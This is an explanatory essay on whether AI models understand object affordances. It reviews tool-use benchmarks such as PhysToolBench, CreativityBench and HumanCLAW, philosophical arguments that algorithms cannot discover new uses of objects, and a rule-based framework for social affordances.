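*PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives models a task and a picture of numbered objects. The model must choose what it needs for the task or answer "None". In the easy problems, the picture includes the usual tool, such as a kitchen knife for cutting vegetables. In the hardest, the usual tool is missing and the model must choose a substitute, such as a coin for tightening a flat-head screw. Another set tests whether the model can identify a tool that no longer works, such as a cracked plunger. Five people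 also took the test, and the last row gives the range of their scores.

| | Usual tool (% correct) | Broken tool (% correct) | Improvised tool (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 36.8 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 93.0 | 22.9 | 49.5 |
| Grok 4 | 73.7 | 52.4 | 39.6 |
| People | 91.7–96.2 | 90.4–94.0 | 81.7–89.1 |

On usual tools, the best models did about as well as people. This only requires associating a tool with the function it was designed for, and text contains many examples of that association. The models did badly on broken tools, such as a cracked plunger, which still has its design function but can no longer be used for it. They may have recognised the plunger and answered based on what plungers are for, without checking the rubber. The scores for broken tools can also be misleading, since a small model called Prismatic got 56% by answering "None" to nearly everything.

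These models are more than a year old and their successors may do better, but tests from 2026 found similar weaknesses in somewhat newer ones. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models about 14,000 problems in text. Each problem listed the objects in a room, with the material, shape and condition of every part. The models had to choose an object to repurpose and say which part to use. On average they chose the expected object 51% of the time, but the expected object and part only 19% of the time. Qwen3-32B scored highest at choosing both, with 26%, while GPT-5.2 scored 18%.

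An answer can be marked wrong on this test even if it would work. GPT-5.2 wrote the descriptions, the uses and the problems, and a language model checked that the expected answer was the best available. Its criteria included how willing people would be to use the thing that way, which partly depends on custom. Qian and colleagues illustrate the task with a key that can open a sealed box because of its sharp tip. In a companion paper, the same group says the key's serrated edge can cut the tape. Either part would work, but if only one answer is allowed, the other has to be marked wrong. Neither paper's main results include a score for people, so it is hard to know how much of the 81% failure rate is due to the models rather than the test.

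The companion paper, *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), replaced the written descriptions with pictures. Each model received a view of a room and could request a closer view of any object or part before answering. GPT-5.4 chose the expected object and part in 19% of problems, and Qwen3-VL-32B, the best model without extra training, did so in 24%. Inspecting more objects didn't reliably help. Qwen3-VL-8B inspected about five objects per problem and GPT-5.4 fewer than two, yet they got the same score.

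Qian and colleagues then trained a much smaller model on examples of careful inspection, paired with tempting mistakes such as describing a sharp edge that wasn't in the picture. Its score rose from 16% to 42% on a test with objects that weren't in the training examples, so it hadn't memorised the answers. But the training and test problems came from the same machine-written database, and some of the gain may come from learning which uses are common in that database.

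Models also have trouble with ordinary tools when a job needs several of them. In *Beyond APIs*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models pick out the tools for a job from a cluttered picture and put them in order. To prepare a wooden shelf, for example, the answer was a handsaw, a plane and a vacuum cleaner. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 21% of the problems exactly right, and its score fell from 34.5% with two tools to 0.5% with six or more. A human annotator got 38% overall but 75% on familiar kinds of work, which suggests that people need to know the trade too. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also helped revise the answer key, so its lead over GPT-5.2, which scored 11%, may partly reflect a key that favours its own answers.

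### Knowing that a sofa is for sitting on, and sitting on it

Whether a model "knows" what something can be used for depends on whether knowing means stating a possible use, judging whether that use would work for a particular body, or carrying it out. SayCan split the work in a similar way between a language model and a value function. The survey *Robot tool use* (2023) also treats perceiving objects, understanding how actions produce effects, and moving the tool as separate skills.

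People, including young children, may also be able to find a new use for an object by handling it even when they can't describe one. In the usual psychological test of creativity with objects, a person lists uses for something that isn't in front of them. *Alternative Object Use in Adults and Children* (2022) contrasts this with a test by the psychologist Ellis Paul Torrance that lets children from the age of three answer by moving.

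The evidence is strongest for models' ability to state what objects can be used for. GPT-5.2 produced most of the material for CreativityBench, including about 157,000 uses of household objects. For example, a full vacuum-cleaner bag could serve as a temporary cushion, and an empty one could store things. Some of these uses are probably poor, and others were already in the model's training text, but a system that could only repeat objects' normal uses wouldn't have written such a list.

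Judging whether a use would work is harder, as the broken tools show. In CreativityBench, when models had chosen the expected object and part, another model rated their explanations out of five. The lowest average, 2.8, was for whether the explanation took account of the thing the tool would act on, though GPT-5.2 scored 4.1.

There is much less evidence about whether models can judge what a person with a particular body could use an object for. The CreativityBench database records what someone must do to the tool first, what the surroundings must be like, and what the tool can act on, but it has no separate entry for the user's strength or size. Glenberg and Robertson pointed out that an adult can hold off a snarling dog with a chair but a small child can't lift one. A model could score full marks on any of these tool tests without accounting for that difference. A better test would keep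 the object the same and change the user, as Warren did with short and tall climbers.

*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models could carry out a use by putting them in charge of a simulated human body. In about half the trials, the model had to find a bed, couch or toilet in a house, walk to it and sit down. In the rest, the target was something else and the model only had to reach it. Every half second, the model received a view from the body's eyes and a short written history, then chose a command such as turning by a certain angle or sitting at a certain height. Other software moved the body and kept it from falling over, so the model only had to decide what to do next.

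Gemini 3.1 did best, finding the target in 65% of all trials and reaching it in 42%, but it sat down successfully in only 17% of the trials that required sitting. GPT-5.5 did so in 3%, and three models never sat down at all. Models often misjudged whether they had arrived or where their body was, and recognising the furniture was not the main problem. Gemini 3.1's body was colliding with something in about 40% of steps.

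Prompting the model a second time, to check each command before the body carried it out, made a large difference. In a smaller trial with another model, Gemma 4, removing this check cut the share of targets reached from 27% to 2%. When prompted to check, the models could sometimes recognise a bad move they had just proposed.

Siyao and colleagues conclude that the models lack awareness of their own bodies. That is a fair description of the failures, but the models had only pictures and text, and nobody had trained them to control a body. A person backing onto a sofa can also feel the edge of the seat against their calves. Vision-language-action models, which are trained to control a body, complete most of the tasks on some simulated benchmarks. The study therefore shows that knowing a sofa is for sitting on doesn't by itself enable a model to sit on one, but it leaves open whether a model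 with touch and practice could.

### How many uses does a screwdriver have?

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that better training won't solve the deeper problem. They say that nobody can list an object's uses in advance, so algorithms can't deal with them, and that only organisms can exploit new affordances. They conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible within the current algorithmic approach to AI.

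The usual example is a screwdriver. Kauffman and Roli (2023), in *A third transition in science?*, note that it can drive a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Someone could also tie it to a stick to spear fish, then rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. Their earlier paper, *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021), makes the same point about an engine block, which can power a car, hold down papers or crack a coconut on one of its corners. The block's uses have no natural order, so nobody can work through them in sequence, and knowing that it makes a good paperweight doesn't let anyone deduce that it will crack coconuts.

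The claim about lists is plausible, because new things create new uses for old ones. Nobody in 1900 could have listed opening a phone's SIM tray as a use for a paper clip. The point about deduction is also correct but proves less than it seems to. Nobody has to deduce that the block can crack a coconut from its use as a paperweight, because both uses follow from properties of the block, such as its weight and hard corners. A program can start from those properties too. It can also guess a use and test it, since an algorithm doesn't have to work by deduction.

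The weakest part of the argument is the step from "no list" to "no algorithm". A program can add any two numbers without a list of all the sums, as in Ullman's argument about mental arithmetic. Connell and Brady's program found that a screwdriver could be used as a hammer, although it had no entry for that use.

A defender could reply that Connell and Brady had already chosen which properties mattered. This reply makes the argument stronger, because the properties that matter for a new use may be ones no programmer thought to include. Stark and Bowyer's chair program could not have identified firewood as a use for a chair, because it had no information about wood. Stoytchev's robot couldn't find a use that needed a movement outside its repertoire. Renting out a fishing spear requires fishermen who can pay, which no one could learn by measuring the screwdriver.

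This limits programs with a fixed set of measurements, but it is less clear that it limits a program that works with language. Twenty-six letters are enough to describe things that didn't exist when people settled on the alphabet. In principle, a trivial program could print every possible sentence of up to fifty words, including every use that anyone could describe in that space. Almost all of the sentences would be nonsense, so the difficulty is in picking out the uses that would work. Physical simulation or trying things out could help a machine do that.

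Roli and colleagues think people can find new uses for a screwdriver even though they can't list all its uses. The lack of a list therefore can't be what stops a machine, so the argument needs some other difference between organisms and algorithms. Jaeger (2023) proposes one in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. He says living things can set their own goals because they continually manufacture themselves, and that algorithms can't. In a July 2026 episode of the Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, he discussed the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

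Even if Jaeger is right about goals, finding a new use for an object often doesn't require choosing a goal. When someone asks a friend for something to tighten a screw with, the friend can think of a coin without caring about the screw. A machine could do the same with a goal that a person supplies. Jaeger's argument may still apply to a machine that has to decide for itself whether a spear would be worth making.

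Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system has no actions that come from "the historicity of internal organization". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objected that this phrase just means memory, which a trained model has in its weights. That objection probably oversimplifies, since a body that rebuilds itself is more than a record of the past. But Roli and colleagues would still need to explain why self-repair is necessary for noticing that a coin fits a slot.

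Kauffman and Roli say they offer a "conceptual demonstration" rather than a mathematical proof. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, found a similar gap in a different argument. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith had argued that nobody can model the human brain and nervous system well enough to build artificial general intelligence. Rapaport replied that they had shown this to be impossible in practice with current mathematics, but not logically impossible.

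### The chair in the museum

Some of the screwdriver's uses depend on other people as well as on its shape. For example, a person can rent out a spear only where others accept renting. *Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology* (2023) makes this criticism of the screwdriver example and draws on Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein's view that affordances depend on a community's abilities and social practices. The postbox example raised the same problem for Gibson.

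Glenberg and Robertson wrote that a chair on display in a museum affords sitting, but cultural norms block the action. This keeps the affordance separate from the rule, as Gibson would presumably have wanted, since the chair would still support a visitor who sat on it.

Vasanth Sarathy and Matthias Scheutz, who work on reasoning in robots, proposed a way for a program to handle such cases. They write affordances as rules that combine what the robot perceives with the context:

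$$\text{features} \wedge \text{context} \Rightarrow_{[\alpha,\,\beta]} \text{affordance}$$

The two numbers, both between 0 and 1, express how certain the rule is. The first, $\alpha$, measures the support for it, and $1 - \beta$ measures the evidence against it. The gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measures the remaining uncertainty. A rule that people may sit on a knee-high seat might have the interval [0.9, 1] in a living room and [0, 0.1] in a museum display. For a chair on the pavement outside a furniture shop, the interval might be [0.3, 0.8], because the chair could be for customers or for sale.

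Rules like these can represent a design function that the light doesn't specify. For example, a program could include the rule that a red box with a slot, on a British street, is for posting letters. Someone has to supply the rule, or the robot has to learn it from people, which fits Costall's view of how people learn conventional meanings. Text should be good for this kind of learning, because people write a great deal about what is allowed and what things are normally for.

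Sarathy and Scheutz's framework covers both physical and social affordances, so a robot can distinguish a chair that people aren't allowed to sit on from one that they physically can't. If a visitor feels faint and the only chair in the room is an exhibit, the robot needs to identify it as something the visitor could still sit on.
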